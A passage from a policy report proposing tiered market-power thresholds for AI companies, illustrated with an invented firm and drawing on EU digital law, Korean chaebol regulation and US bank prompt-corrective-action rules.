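- Supply: what other AI developers buy, whether chips, rented computing or access to models. The company's highest share counts.
- Public services: essential services that rely on an AI supplier, with more weight for those that would take longer to switch.

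| Tier | Indicator level | Persistence | How it applies | Executor | Exit, after a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year | Automatic | Filing office | Revenue below $400 million |
| 2. Audit | Above 10% on any one indicator | Six-month average | Automatic | Independent auditor, under the filing office | None above 8% |
| 3. Mandatory review | Above 15% on any two, counting both sides of a planned deal | Six-month average; none for a planned deal | Automatic duty to notify; discretionary refusal | Competition authority | Fewer than two above 12% |
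| 4. Access duties | Above 30% on any three, or above 65% on one | Four quarters in a row | Presumptive | Competition authority | Fewer than three above 24%, and none above 52% |
| 5. Structural remedy | Above 65% on any three | Three years in a row | Discretionary | Court, at the authority's request | Fewer than three above 52% before judgment; a completed sale is permanent |

### Where the numbers come from

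The revenue test for disclosure comes from California and, according to the text in AGORA, uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. The 10% threshold for audits follows the Digital Services Act, which imposes its heaviest duties, including an audit, on services whose users number at least about a tenth of the EU's population. That law also averages user numbers over six months. The 15% threshold for review is the minimum company share in Neal's proposed Concentrated Industries Act, although Neal attached a much harsher consequence to it.

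The two higher levels come from American cases. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court presumed a merger illegal because it would have given the merged bank at least 30% of its market. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. The ladder uses 65%, just above the range he doubted. The three-year test for a structural remedy comes from the Digital Markets Act. The exit levels are four-fifths of the entry levels, a fraction with no source in law.

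These numbers have much less authority when used for a new purpose. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete, and nothing special happens to a company's power between 29% and 31%. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a proposal for tiered rules on AI that infers what people think or feel, calls its thresholds provisional legal design rather than validated measurements, and allows that experience might support a different number of tiers. Both points also apply to the ladder here.

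Simple numbers still have advantages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but warns that a metric which works today may work less well in a year. Neal's group preferred rules because it thought that nobody could gather all the data relevant to a case, and that even the best judges could not weigh it properly (the report is reprinted with Hovenkamp's introduction). Somebody should therefore review the levels every year, but companies should know them in advance.

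The computing indicator covers capacity for running models as well as training them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing computing thresholds for AI and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses to answer requests. A company could therefore serve half the world with a model that took relatively little computing to train and stay below every threshold.

### Four years of one company

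Larkfield is an invented AI developer with revenue well above $500 million. Its shares change only at the start of each year, which keeps the example simple.

| Year | Computing | Model revenue | Supply | Public services | Highest tier in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 22% | 12% | 4% | Audit |
| 2 | 31% | 38% | 33% | 9% | Review |
| 3 | 27% | 32% | 26% | 9% | Access duties, from about November |
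| 4 | 34% | 40% | 35% | 12% | Access duties |

In year 1 Larkfield is above 10% on three indicators, so it needs an audit. The law would have to give it time to find an auditor. In Illinois, a developer that first qualifies after the audit rules take effect will have 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Late in the year, Larkfield agrees to merge with a cloud company. Larkfield on its own is above 15% on only one indicator, but the ladder counts both companies' shares, so it must notify the competition authority. Without that rule, the merger would have taken Larkfield past the review tier before anyone could review the deal. The authority approves the merger because the two companies barely compete with each other.

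Larkfield is then above 30% on three indicators for all of year 2, which triggers the presumption for access duties. If the authority works at the pace of the Digital Markets Act, the duties begin about ten months later, around November of year 3. By then, only Larkfield's model revenue is still above 30%.

If the ladder used a single threshold for entry and exit, Larkfield would leave the access tier at the end of year 3, after about two months of duties. It would meet the trigger again at the end of year 4, and its duties would resume late in year 5. Rivals could hardly build a business on access that lasts two months and then stops for almost two years. Under the ladder's actual rules, Larkfield stays in the tier because three of its shares are still above 24%.

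Larkfield also lost less power in year 3 than the fall in its share suggests. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Larkfield's share could fall from 31% to 27% while its own capacity more than doubled. It lost ground to rivals, but a hospital that depends on it is still just as dependent.

### Why the exit is lower than the entry

A gap between the two levels also protects against measurement error. Suppose a company's true share stays at 30%, while the measured share varies around it with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The measured share would be below 30% half the time, so with a single threshold the company would keep moving in and out. The measured share would fall below 24% only when the error exceeded three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 measurements.

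Existing laws handle exits in different ways. California's revenue test uses the same threshold for entry and exit, so a developer with revenue close to $500 million could gain and lose duties every year. The Digital Services Act also uses one threshold, but it ends a designation only after a full year below it. The Digital Markets Act requires three years of figures to presume that a service is entrenched, but one year's figures were enough to release Facebook Marketplace.

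The gap is somewhat unfair because, in year 3, Larkfield has duties that a rival with the same shares that had never reached 30% would not have. A company that has lost its power should have another way to end its duties. Under Article 4 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to reconsider its designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially, and its duties continue during the regular reviews. The ladder could copy both rules.

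The ladder also needs a way to end officials' powers. Manne doubted that the special commission and court in Hart's bill would finish restructuring industries and then give up their power. A clause that ends the whole regime unless the legislature renews it, perhaps every five years, would partly meet this objection. But the regime might expire just as a company became powerful enough to lobby against renewal.

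### Waiting for certainty

Persistence rules filter out companies whose lead won't last, such as one with a popular new model that rivals match within months. Waiting is risky in AI, though, because a company can more than double its computing capacity in four quarters. The ladder therefore sets the longest waiting period for the measure that is hardest to undo.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes shorter measurement periods, from weeks to a few quarters, because AI capabilities change much faster than the credit cycles that bank regulators watch. His system adapts bank regulation to the AI models that developers use internally, and would require more testing, outside audits and tighter controls for riskier models. It is mainly about safety, but it includes a stricter tier for "systemically important" AI companies, based partly on how much computing power they hold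 and how many others have built on their models.

### Skipping a tier

Each tier has its own trigger, so a company can enter the ladder at a higher tier without passing through the lower ones. Nvidia's 83% share of the AI chip market would meet the single-indicator test for access duties if it lasted four quarters, even though Nvidia may have a small share of everything else. The duties would cover only chips.

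Even four quarters may be too long to wait after a sudden jump. Mehta combines his moving averages with what he calls hybrid cliff-triggers. The average sets the normal level of control, but a test result above a limit announced in advance tightens the controls at once. The ladder could include a similar trigger for a company whose shares reach 45% on three indicators, which is one and a half times the access level. The company would have to keep supplying existing customers on equal terms while the authority examined its case. Data sharing should wait for the final decision, because a company can't take back data it has already handed over.

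Article 17 of the Digital Markets Act also allows early action, but only after an investigation of about a year. The investigation makes mistakes less likely, but an AI company might entrench its position in the meantime.

If a laboratory's unreleased models suddenly pull ahead, the trigger would have to be a test of the models themselves rather than market shares. An immediate audit and review would be safer than access duties, since making a company sell an untested model could be dangerous.

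### Combining four indicators

The ladder requires one high indicator at the audit tier, two at the review tier and usually three for access duties, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose that a company either is dominant or isn't, that each indicator is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all four correctly flag a dominant company is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the chance that all four wrongly flag a company that isn't dominant is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

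A rule that requires at least three of the four catches a dominant company with probability

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.82

where the first term covers the four ways in which exactly one indicator can be wrong. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance of a wrong flag, 0.027.

| Indicators required | Dominant companies caught | Others wrongly flagged | Caught, if errors are correlated | Wrongly flagged, if errors are correlated |
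|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 59% | 90% | 40% |
| Any two | 97% | 18% | 89% | 19% |
| Any three | 82% | 2.7% | 81% | 11% |
| All four | 41% | 0.16% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose 50 companies file reports and five are dominant. A three-of-four rule would on average catch four of the five and wrongly flag one other. A two-of-four rule would catch nearly all five but wrongly flag eight others. The two-of-four rule is better only if missing a dominant company does more than nine times as much harm as burdening an ordinary one. That may well be true for a review, which mostly means waiting a few weeks for an answer. It is less obvious for access duties, which can reduce investment for years.

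By this arithmetic, requiring only one indicator would wrongly flag about 27 of the 45 ordinary companies. That looks too loose, but it is tolerable for audits because the audit can correct the figures. A company that is above 10% only because of a counting error should leave the tier once the auditor finds the error.

Besanson rejects triggers based on a single condition because they produce too many false positives, so he requires all four of his conditions to hold. If these were four readings of the same thing, each right 80% of the time, his rule would miss 59% of dominant companies. The conditions measure different things, however, so the calculation applies only loosely.

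Mehta's main measure of risk has a similar weakness. It multiplies three numbers:

risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely used AI systems. Because the numbers are multiplied, one low value can make the whole score low. For example, a very capable model that a company keeps sealed off internally would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach value for highly capable models, and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed.

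### When the errors are related

The right-hand columns of the table assume a correlation of 0.5 between errors. Half the time, a common cause makes all four indicators right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. The three-of-four rule then wrongly flags 11% of ordinary companies, four times as many as when errors are independent. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every rule would catch 80% of the companies it should and wrongly flag 20% of ordinary ones, and three of the four indicators would add no information.

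Errors in the indicators are likely to be somewhat correlated. Missing reports from Chinese companies, for example, would distort the computing, revenue and supply shares together. Adding a fifth indicator from the same filings would barely help. Checking the filings against a separate source, such as electricity use or customers' own records, would be better.

Requiring indicators to persist helps only to the extent that errors change from one period to the next. If errors were independent between periods, requiring three of four indicators in two separate periods would cut wrong flags from 2.7% to 0.07%, but it would catch only 67% of dominant companies. In practice, a company that misclassifies its revenue this year will probably do the same next year.

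The 80% figure is invented, because nobody can measure how accurate these indicators are without an agreed list of dominant companies. The calculation also treats dominance as one thing that all four indicators detect. But a company can control nearly all chips and little else without any indicator being wrong, which is why the ladder has the separate 65% route to access duties.

### Triggers beyond market share

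*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls for triggers for a much broader kind of power. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. Each actor can hold five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, accepted authority and physical force. The paper argues that policy should keep any one actor from dominating the others.

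They argue that monitoring power must be paired with conditions that signal when to intervene. Otherwise governments may mistake a temporary surge for a lasting change and act too early, or wait too long. Some of their possible triggers are numerical, such as indices of market concentration and scores for how suddenly power is shifting. Others require judgement, such as a collapse in an institution's legitimacy or one actor's repeated failure to check another.

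The proposal gives no thresholds or tiers, so it is a long way from a working ladder. Some of its signs would also come late. Once institutions have lost their legitimacy, for example, the government may no longer be able to carry out a severe measure. Market concentration is the easiest trigger to use, but regulators already have it.

Its most useful addition is a way for the people affected to report that a check is failing and demand a response, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose. In the specimen ladder, a group of customers or public bodies could petition the competition authority, which would have to investigate or publish its reasons for refusing. A petition could show a hospital's dependence on one supplier long before the world totals did. Rivals would file weak petitions too, so the authority would need to be able to dismiss them quickly.

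On the broader view, the specimen ladder is also incomplete because it applies only to companies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of a government that introduces AI surveillance in an emergency and keeps it afterwards. They suggest that such powers should expire automatically and that an independent board should be able to revoke them. Mehta warns that a government could use a safety regulator to coerce developers or punish those out of political favour. A complete ladder would also need triggers for governments, and executors that those governments don't control.

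### Four open questions

Larkfield's path through the ladder assumed that everyone would play their part, which leaves four questions open:

- Avoidance: would Larkfield hold its third indicator at 29%, or move computing contracts to a partner, to stay out of the access tier?
- Official inaction: would the competition authority impose the duties once the figures met the trigger, or find reasons to wait?
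- Legality: how much could the law let happen automatically before Larkfield had a hearing?
- Executor: which agency or court would have the staff, the independence and the jurisdiction to carry out each tier, especially if Larkfield's data centres, customers and headquarters were in different countries?

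## Do firms change their behaviour to stay under thresholds?

Larkfield would know in advance that a third share above 30% brings access duties. Defenders of numerical triggers like this clarity because companies can plan for the rule and officials can't relax it for a company they favour. Critics expect Larkfield to report 29%, just under the threshold, without giving up any of the power it had at 31%.

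A company near a threshold may stay under it by giving up some actual power, for example by leaving computing capacity for a rival to rent. A ladder is meant to produce roughly this result. The critics' argument depends on companies lowering the measured figure while keeping their power, and the longest test of that argument comes from South Korea.

### South Korea's ladder for business groups

Families control much of the South Korean economy through chaebols such as Samsung and Hyundai, which are groups of legally separate companies. Hong's *Korea's Chaebol Regulations and the Relationship between Competition and Company Law* describes how legislators amended the competition law in 1986 to limit the concentration of economic power. The first rules banned holding companies and cross-shareholding, in which two affiliates own shares in each other. They also capped companies' total investment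 in affiliates and restricted the voting rights of a group's insurers and finance companies. Korea limited debt guarantees between affiliates in 1992 and banned them in 1998.

A group comes under these rules because of its size, even if it has broken no law. Each spring the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) adds up the assets of each group's affiliates and publishes a list that takes effect on 1 May. Asia Economy's *The Era of 100 Large Business Groups Begins* gives the 2026 results.

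| Tier | Total assets | Groups | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 5 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) | 102 | Disclosure duties; no undue benefits for the controlling family and other related parties |
| Cross-shareholding restrictions | 12 trillion won (about $8 billion) | 47 of the 102 | The same, plus bans on cross-shareholding, circular shareholding and debt guarantees, and limits on financial affiliates' votes |

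South Korea now sets the upper threshold at 0.5% of GDP, after years of trouble with fixed amounts. According to the OECD's *Reforming the large business groups to promote productivity and inclusion in Korea* (2018), a threshold of 2 trillion won covered 43 groups in 2002 and 79 by 2008. The government raised it to 5 trillion, and the number fell to 48 before climbing again to 65. It then raised the threshold to 10 trillion, which left 31 groups in 2017. The disclosure threshold is still a fixed amount, which is partly why the number of groups in that tier passed 100 for the first time in 2026.

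### Whether groups stayed small

Korean businesses often say the rules make them afraid to grow. Asia Economy's *Growth is Scary* describes Samchully, an energy group that had 9.86 trillion won in assets when the upper tier began at 10 trillion. Samchully wanted to stay below that threshold because crossing it would have raised the number of regulations it faced from 274 to 342. The Korea Times' *Biz lobby says excessive regulation hurt GDP by $75.2 bil. in 2025* (2026) reports a much broader claim about all the taxes and rules that increase with company size, but the claim comes from a chamber of commerce that wants them relaxed.

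Other groups have crossed the thresholds by choice. In 2026 Kyobo Life Insurance entered the upper tier because it bought a savings bank, and Woongjin returned to the disclosure tier after buying a funeral company. The OECD notes that the number of designated groups rose by about half between 2002 and 2016, although the threshold was 0.3% of GDP in both years.

*The value of official business group affiliation* (2022) studied companies whose groups left the list when the government doubled the threshold in 2016. Their value and investment fell substantially, though they should have gained if designation had been mainly a burden. The study attributes the fall partly to corporate governance and greater difficulty in raising money. The evidence that South Korea's thresholds keep groups small is mostly anecdotal, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

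### Whether families lost control

Families have responded much more precisely to limits on ownership. The rule against undue benefits used to apply to listed companies in which the controlling family held at least 30%. In February 2015, just before new penalties took effect, Hyundai's chairman and his son cut their combined stake in the group's logistics company, Hyundai Glovis, from 43.39% to 29.99%. They remained its largest shareholders, according to Just Auto. The threshold fell to 20% on 30 December 2021. Within a week the family sold another 10%, leaving the son, by then chairman, with 19.99% (KED Global, *Carlyle buys $510 mn stake in Hyundai Glovis*, 2022).

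The sales left the family with less to gain from steering profits to the company, because its stake was smaller, but the chairman was still the largest shareholder. PYMNTS reports that some other groups got below 30% by using a rule that lets relatives' businesses leave a group.

The ban on cross-shareholding had a simpler gap. Two companies could no longer own shares in each other, but A could own shares in B, B in C, and C in A. Groups increasingly used such loops until the government banned new ones in 2014. By 2025 only five groups still had any (Asia Economy's *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership*). Many groups switched to holding companies, which became legal again in 1999. Asia Economy (2025) counts 45 holding-company groups with a controlling shareholder, up from eight in 2016.

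A holding company is easier for outsiders to understand than a loop, but it still lets a small stake control a great deal. Suppose a family owns 25% of company A, which owns 40% of company B, which owns 25% of company D. The family's economic stake in D is only

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 2.5%

If the family controls A and B, however, it also controls 25% of the votes in D.

In the 30 largest groups, families' own stakes fell from 16% in 1989 to less than 4% in 2016, while affiliates' stakes rose from 31% to 51%. 김 (2026) reports in *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%…공정위 "소유·지배 괴리"* that families in designated groups now directly own 3.5% on average, while they and other insiders, mainly affiliates, together own 61.4%. The ten largest groups' assets grew from 53.1% of GDP in 2010 to 70.5% in 2019.

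Hong concludes that economic power is more concentrated than when the rules began, but that it might have become even more concentrated without them. Nobody can check this because there is no similar country without the rules to compare with. The law clearly changed how families hold their companies, but did much less to reduce their control.

### Companies with 49 employees and banks with $10 billion

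Economists have measured avoidance more cleanly elsewhere, by counting companies on either side of a size threshold. Without a rule, the number of companies should decline smoothly as size increases. An excess just below the threshold and a gap just above it suggest that companies are limiting their size to avoid the rule. The size of this distortion indicates how much the rule costs them.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applies this method to France, where many labour laws apply to companies with 50 or more employees. More than twice as many manufacturers had 49 employees as had 50. Using data from 1995 to 2007, the paper estimates that the laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. It estimates the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

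Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-dependent Regulation Thresholds*, concluded that much of the French bunching came from companies reporting fewer employees than they had. Companies could under-report in the same way under a ladder that relies on their own figures, which is a good reason to check those figures against separate records.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American banks with at least $10 billion in assets face closer supervision and a cap on debit card fees. The cap roughly halved what they earned on each purchase. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used the bunching of banks below the Act's thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. The costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

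This method needs a large number of companies, so it wouldn't work at the top of an AI ladder, where at most three can hold more than 30% of anything. If Larkfield stayed at 29% for two years, officials would have to examine its contracts to tell whether it was avoiding the access tier or had stopped gaining on its rivals.

### Which AI figures are easy to change

| Figure | How a company could lower it | How officials could check | Difficulty for the company |
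|---|---|---|---|
| Model revenue | Sell through a partner, or bundle the model with other software and assign most of the price to that | Compare both companies' accounts | Low |
| Users | Split a service into several apps, or exclude people who don't log in | Inspect server logs | Low |
| Computing owned | Have an investment fund own the data centre and rent it back | Ask who uses it | Low |
| Chip deliveries | Buy through intermediaries | Compare with the chipmakers' sales records | High |
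| Power supply | Spread computing over more sites | Use grid connections and electricity bills | High |

Companies already separate ownership from use for ordinary financial reasons. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and Meta rents the site. An indicator based only on ownership would attribute most of the data centre to Blue Owl, which doesn't develop AI models. The five-tier ladder avoids this because it also counts the capacity a company uses.

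Electricity use is a good check on a company's reported chip count because chips can't run without power. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, so a company that reports that many but draws 280 megawatts has probably left something out. Officials would need to know which chips the company uses, since newer ones do more work per watt. Electricity use doesn't show who controls the computing.

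### Influence without a merger

Partnerships are the most important way AI companies gain power that ordinary measures miss. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and committed about $13 billion over the following years. It received a share of OpenAI's profits, rights to use its models, and for several years the exclusive right to supply its computing. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and became its main cloud and training partner. Neither investor bought a majority stake.

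Competition authorities looked at these deals and mostly found that they couldn't review them as mergers. In March 2025 the UK's CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The European Commission had also found no lasting change of control. The CMA dropped its case on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small, so it never had to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it found that Google's partnership with Anthropic gave Google no material influence.

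None of this shows that the companies designed their deals to avoid merger control. They had other reasons, including the developers' need for money and computing and their wish to stay independent. But the British turnover test measured Anthropic's existing UK sales, which were a poor guide to its future importance.

According to a January 2025 FTC staff report, the Microsoft and Amazon partnerships, and Google's with Anthropic, gave the cloud companies various rights to be consulted, to control some decisions or to share revenue. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services, and the cloud companies could obtain sensitive technical and business information. The FTC didn't decide whether the deals were illegal.

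In September 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and the related licence as a merger, then cleared it because the effect on competition was small. An authority can therefore review a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as an acquisition, provided merger law is broad enough.

### Counting companies together

South Korea's *Enforcement Decree of the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act* (2025) offers a model for deciding which companies to count as one. A company belongs to a group if the group's controlling person and related parties own at least 30% of it and are its largest investor. It also belongs if that person has a dominant influence over its management, for example by appointing half of its executives or through dealings beyond the ordinary scope. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, which would not meet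 the 30% test. OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services might still meet the influence test.

The rule for counting a partner's revenue can matter more than the level of the threshold. Suppose a cloud company earns 8% of the world's model revenue and owns 27% of a developer that earns 25%. Ignoring the stake gives the company 8%, which is below the audit level in the five-tier ladder. Adding 27% of the developer's share gives 14.75%, just under the review level, and adding all of it gives 33%, above the access level. A sensible rule might add the developer's whole share if the investor can influence its important decisions, and otherwise only the part proportional to the stake. If two investors both influence the same developer, its revenue would count twice, but that does little harm when the aim is to measure each investor's reach.

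Companies will fight over such rules. In April 2026 the KFTC named Bom Kim, founder of the online retailer Coupang, as the person who controls the group, in place of the company. Asia Economy's *KFTC Changes “Same Person” for the First Time in 5 Years* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on the role of Kim's brother in management. Coupang replied that neither man owns shares in its Korean affiliates. It sued, and a court temporarily suspended the change, according to Asia Economy.

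Groups can also leave affiliates out of their filings. *대기업집단 규제 강화···계열사 누락에 총수 직접 책임 묻는다* (한, 2026) reports that false filings can already lead to up to two years in prison, and that the KFTC plans to fine the heads of groups personally for omissions. An AI ladder could similarly require a senior executive to sign the list of affiliates and major computing contracts.

### Averages, anti-avoidance clauses and a backstop

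Averaging over several quarters stops a company from getting under a threshold by lowering its figures for a few days, as some banks do in December. It would not have helped with Hyundai Glovis, where the family's share sales were permanent. In such cases, officials have to change the formula. When South Korea lowered the family-ownership threshold to 20%, it also extended the rule to subsidiaries in which the covered companies hold more than half the shares. The number of companies covered rose from 265 to 835 in 2022 (김, 2026, *대기업집단 사익편취 규제대상 1047개…사상 첫 1000개 돌파*).

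The KFTC now plans to exclude a company's holdings of its own shares when calculating the family's stake (김 (2026), in *공정위, 대기업 규율 '고삐'…사익편취·중복상장 기준 손질*). If a company holds 10% of its own shares, a family stake of 19.99% would count as 19.99 ÷ 0.9, or about 22.2%, and the rule would apply. Such corrections work, but changing the Glovis threshold took almost seven years.

A general anti-avoidance clause lets officials act without waiting for a new formula. Article 36 of the Korean law prohibits acts of circumvention (Korea Fair Trade Commission, 2025). The EU's Digital Markets Act bars companies from splitting up a service to get around its user thresholds. American merger rules require officials to disregard any arrangement meant to avoid a filing and to judge the substance of the deal.

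Purpose is hard to prove, though, because most restructurings also have a business reason. Meta could say that renting Hyperion spreads the cost of building it. It would be easier to ask whether a company still has the use, profit or control it appears to have given away. If Larkfield transferred two percentage points of computing to a partner but kept first claim on the chips, its share would stay at 31%. If a rival could freely rent those chips, Larkfield's share would have fallen, and officials should accept the lower figure even if the transfer's only purpose was to avoid the tier.

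The last safeguard is to let the authority apply a tier to a company below its threshold. To limit favouritism, the law could allow this only for companies within a fifth of the access level, so Larkfield could still be covered at 29% but not at 23%. But this would miss companies whose power the indicators don't measure at all, such as the providers of the cloud services that the European Commission is trying to designate. To cover them, the authority would need broader discretion, and it should have to publish its evidence that the indicators understate their power.

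## Do automatic triggers make regulators act?

Broad discretion helps only if officials use it, and supporters of automatic tiers doubt that they will. An authority that orders Larkfield to open its service to rivals can expect a lawsuit and angry politicians straight away. The harm from waiting comes later and often falls on people who never learn what caused it. An automatic tier takes the choice away from officials. Critics reply that officials who want to wait will still find a way to do so, or that the figures will meet the trigger only when it is too late to help.

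American bank regulation provides a test of both claims. A 1991 law requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps, called prompt corrective action, as a bank's capital falls. These tiers respond to weakness instead of power, but regulators face much the same temptation to wait.

### The delays that led to the law

In the early 1980s, interest rates rose far above what savings and loan associations earned on their old mortgages, and many became insolvent. Regulators let hundreds of them stay open, partly because the insurance fund didn't have the money to pay their depositors and partly because some owners had political allies. In 1987, five senators met the regulators examining Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised money for the senators. The government seized Lincoln two years later, at a cost of about $3 billion. The whole crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion, partly because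 insolvent lenders made risky loans when they had little left to lose.

Commercial banks had similar problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half the cases, supervision failed to raise the bank's capital or correct the underlying problem. The regulators had wide discretion but preferred to work informally with banks. A second GAO document on the 72 cases, also called *Bank Supervision*, concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. It called for a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action. Congress created one in December 1991 and tied its mandatory steps to a bank's capital.

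### Five categories and a 90-day deadline

A bank's category depends on three ratios. The first two are total capital and Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, as percentages of risk-weighted assets. The third, the leverage ratio, is Tier 1 capital as a percentage of total assets. A bank that misses any of the three minimums is undercapitalised. The table gives the ratios that applied during the 2008 crisis. Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 levels and added a ratio for common equity.

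| Category | Total capital / Tier 1 / leverage | What the law requires | What regulators may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% / 6% / 5% | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised | Moving an unsafe bank down one category |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% / 4% / 4% | The same, plus limits on deposits bought through brokers | Treating an unsafe bank as undercapitalised |
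| Undercapitalised | Below 8%, 4% or 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth; approval for acquisitions and new branches | Any step from the next category |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | At least one step from a list; no executive bonuses without approval | Further steps, including dismissing directors and selling subsidiaries |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure or government control within 90 days, with a narrow exception | Further limits on activities |

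The system mixes all three kinds of tier. For a significantly undercapitalised bank, for example, regulators choose from a list of steps, but the U.S. Code makes some of them presumptive. Regulators must make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliates and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless they decide that a step would not serve the law's purpose.

Under the 90-day rule, a regulator can keep a critically undercapitalised bank open only if it explains in writing why another course would be better and gets the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and would bear the loss. The decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must close it.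 The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, improving finances and a record of following its plan, and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

### What happened after 2008

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the financial crisis was the first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 had recovered.

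All 270 failures cost the fund money, although the law's main aim was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first entering the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' finances, losses were one to three percentage points lower at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action, but the difference was not statistically significant.

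This comparison is a limited test of the law. The same rules covered all the banks, so GAO could not observe what would have happened without them, and the comparison group of 25 was small. The comparison also leaves out banks that stayed sound because they held extra capital to avoid the triggers. FDIC officials cited this effect as one of the law's benefits. Federal regulators told GAO that the rules helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to wait. FDIC officials said the 90 days gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank, which led to higher bids.

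Closures still seem to have come late. A bank that closes while it still has some capital should cost the fund little, but the median losses were more than a quarter of a bank's assets. These losses don't show whether regulators acted faster than before 1991.

Officials mostly applied the mandatory steps. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that regulators had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately. It attributed the disappointing results to the policy's reliance on capital and to how suddenly the downturn came.

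Regulators were much slower to use their discretion. The 1991 law requires an inspector general to investigate any bank failure that causes a large loss, now set at more than $50 million. GAO used these reviews and similar evaluations to study 136 failures. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% for later failures. Lack of information was rarely the reason for the delay. In a group of 252 failed banks, more than four-fifths had been on a regulator's watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

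The supporters of automatic tiers were therefore right about discretion. The trigger itself had the other weakness that critics expect.

### Why capital gave so little warning

A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which can be long after borrowers have stopped paying. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and $1.1 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of 11%. A fifth of its loans go bad, and it loses half their value. Until it records the loss, it can look well capitalised. Once it writes off the $1 billion, it has $100 million of capital against $9 billion of assets, a ratio of about 1.1%, which is low enough for the 90-day rule.

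Something similar happened at many banks in the crisis. Nearly half of the failed banks GAO studied had been undercapitalised for two or fewer quarters before they failed. Of the banks that went through the process, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the first corrective step came. Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail in American history, never entered the process.

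Researchers had warned about this in the 1990s. One study cited by GAO found that most banks at serious risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised under the new rules.

Other indicators predicted trouble earlier, one to two years ahead. GAO built a statistical model that also used earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. An increase of one standard deviation in bad loans, for example, raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. In early 2008, the model's average estimated risk of failure was about 20% for banks that later failed without meeting the capital trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

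The drawback is false alarms. If a bank has a 20% risk of failing within a year, closing it would be wrong four times out of five, but the same risk would easily justify an inspection or a limit on growth. Leading indicators therefore suit mild tiers. Severe tiers need stronger evidence, which usually arrives later.

Kupiec's *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016) recommends a ratio based on a bank's bad assets as an early warning that the public could also follow. In 2011, GAO asked regulators to consider triggers other than capital. They did, but had not adopted the idea when the next large banks failed, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

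### Silicon Valley Bank

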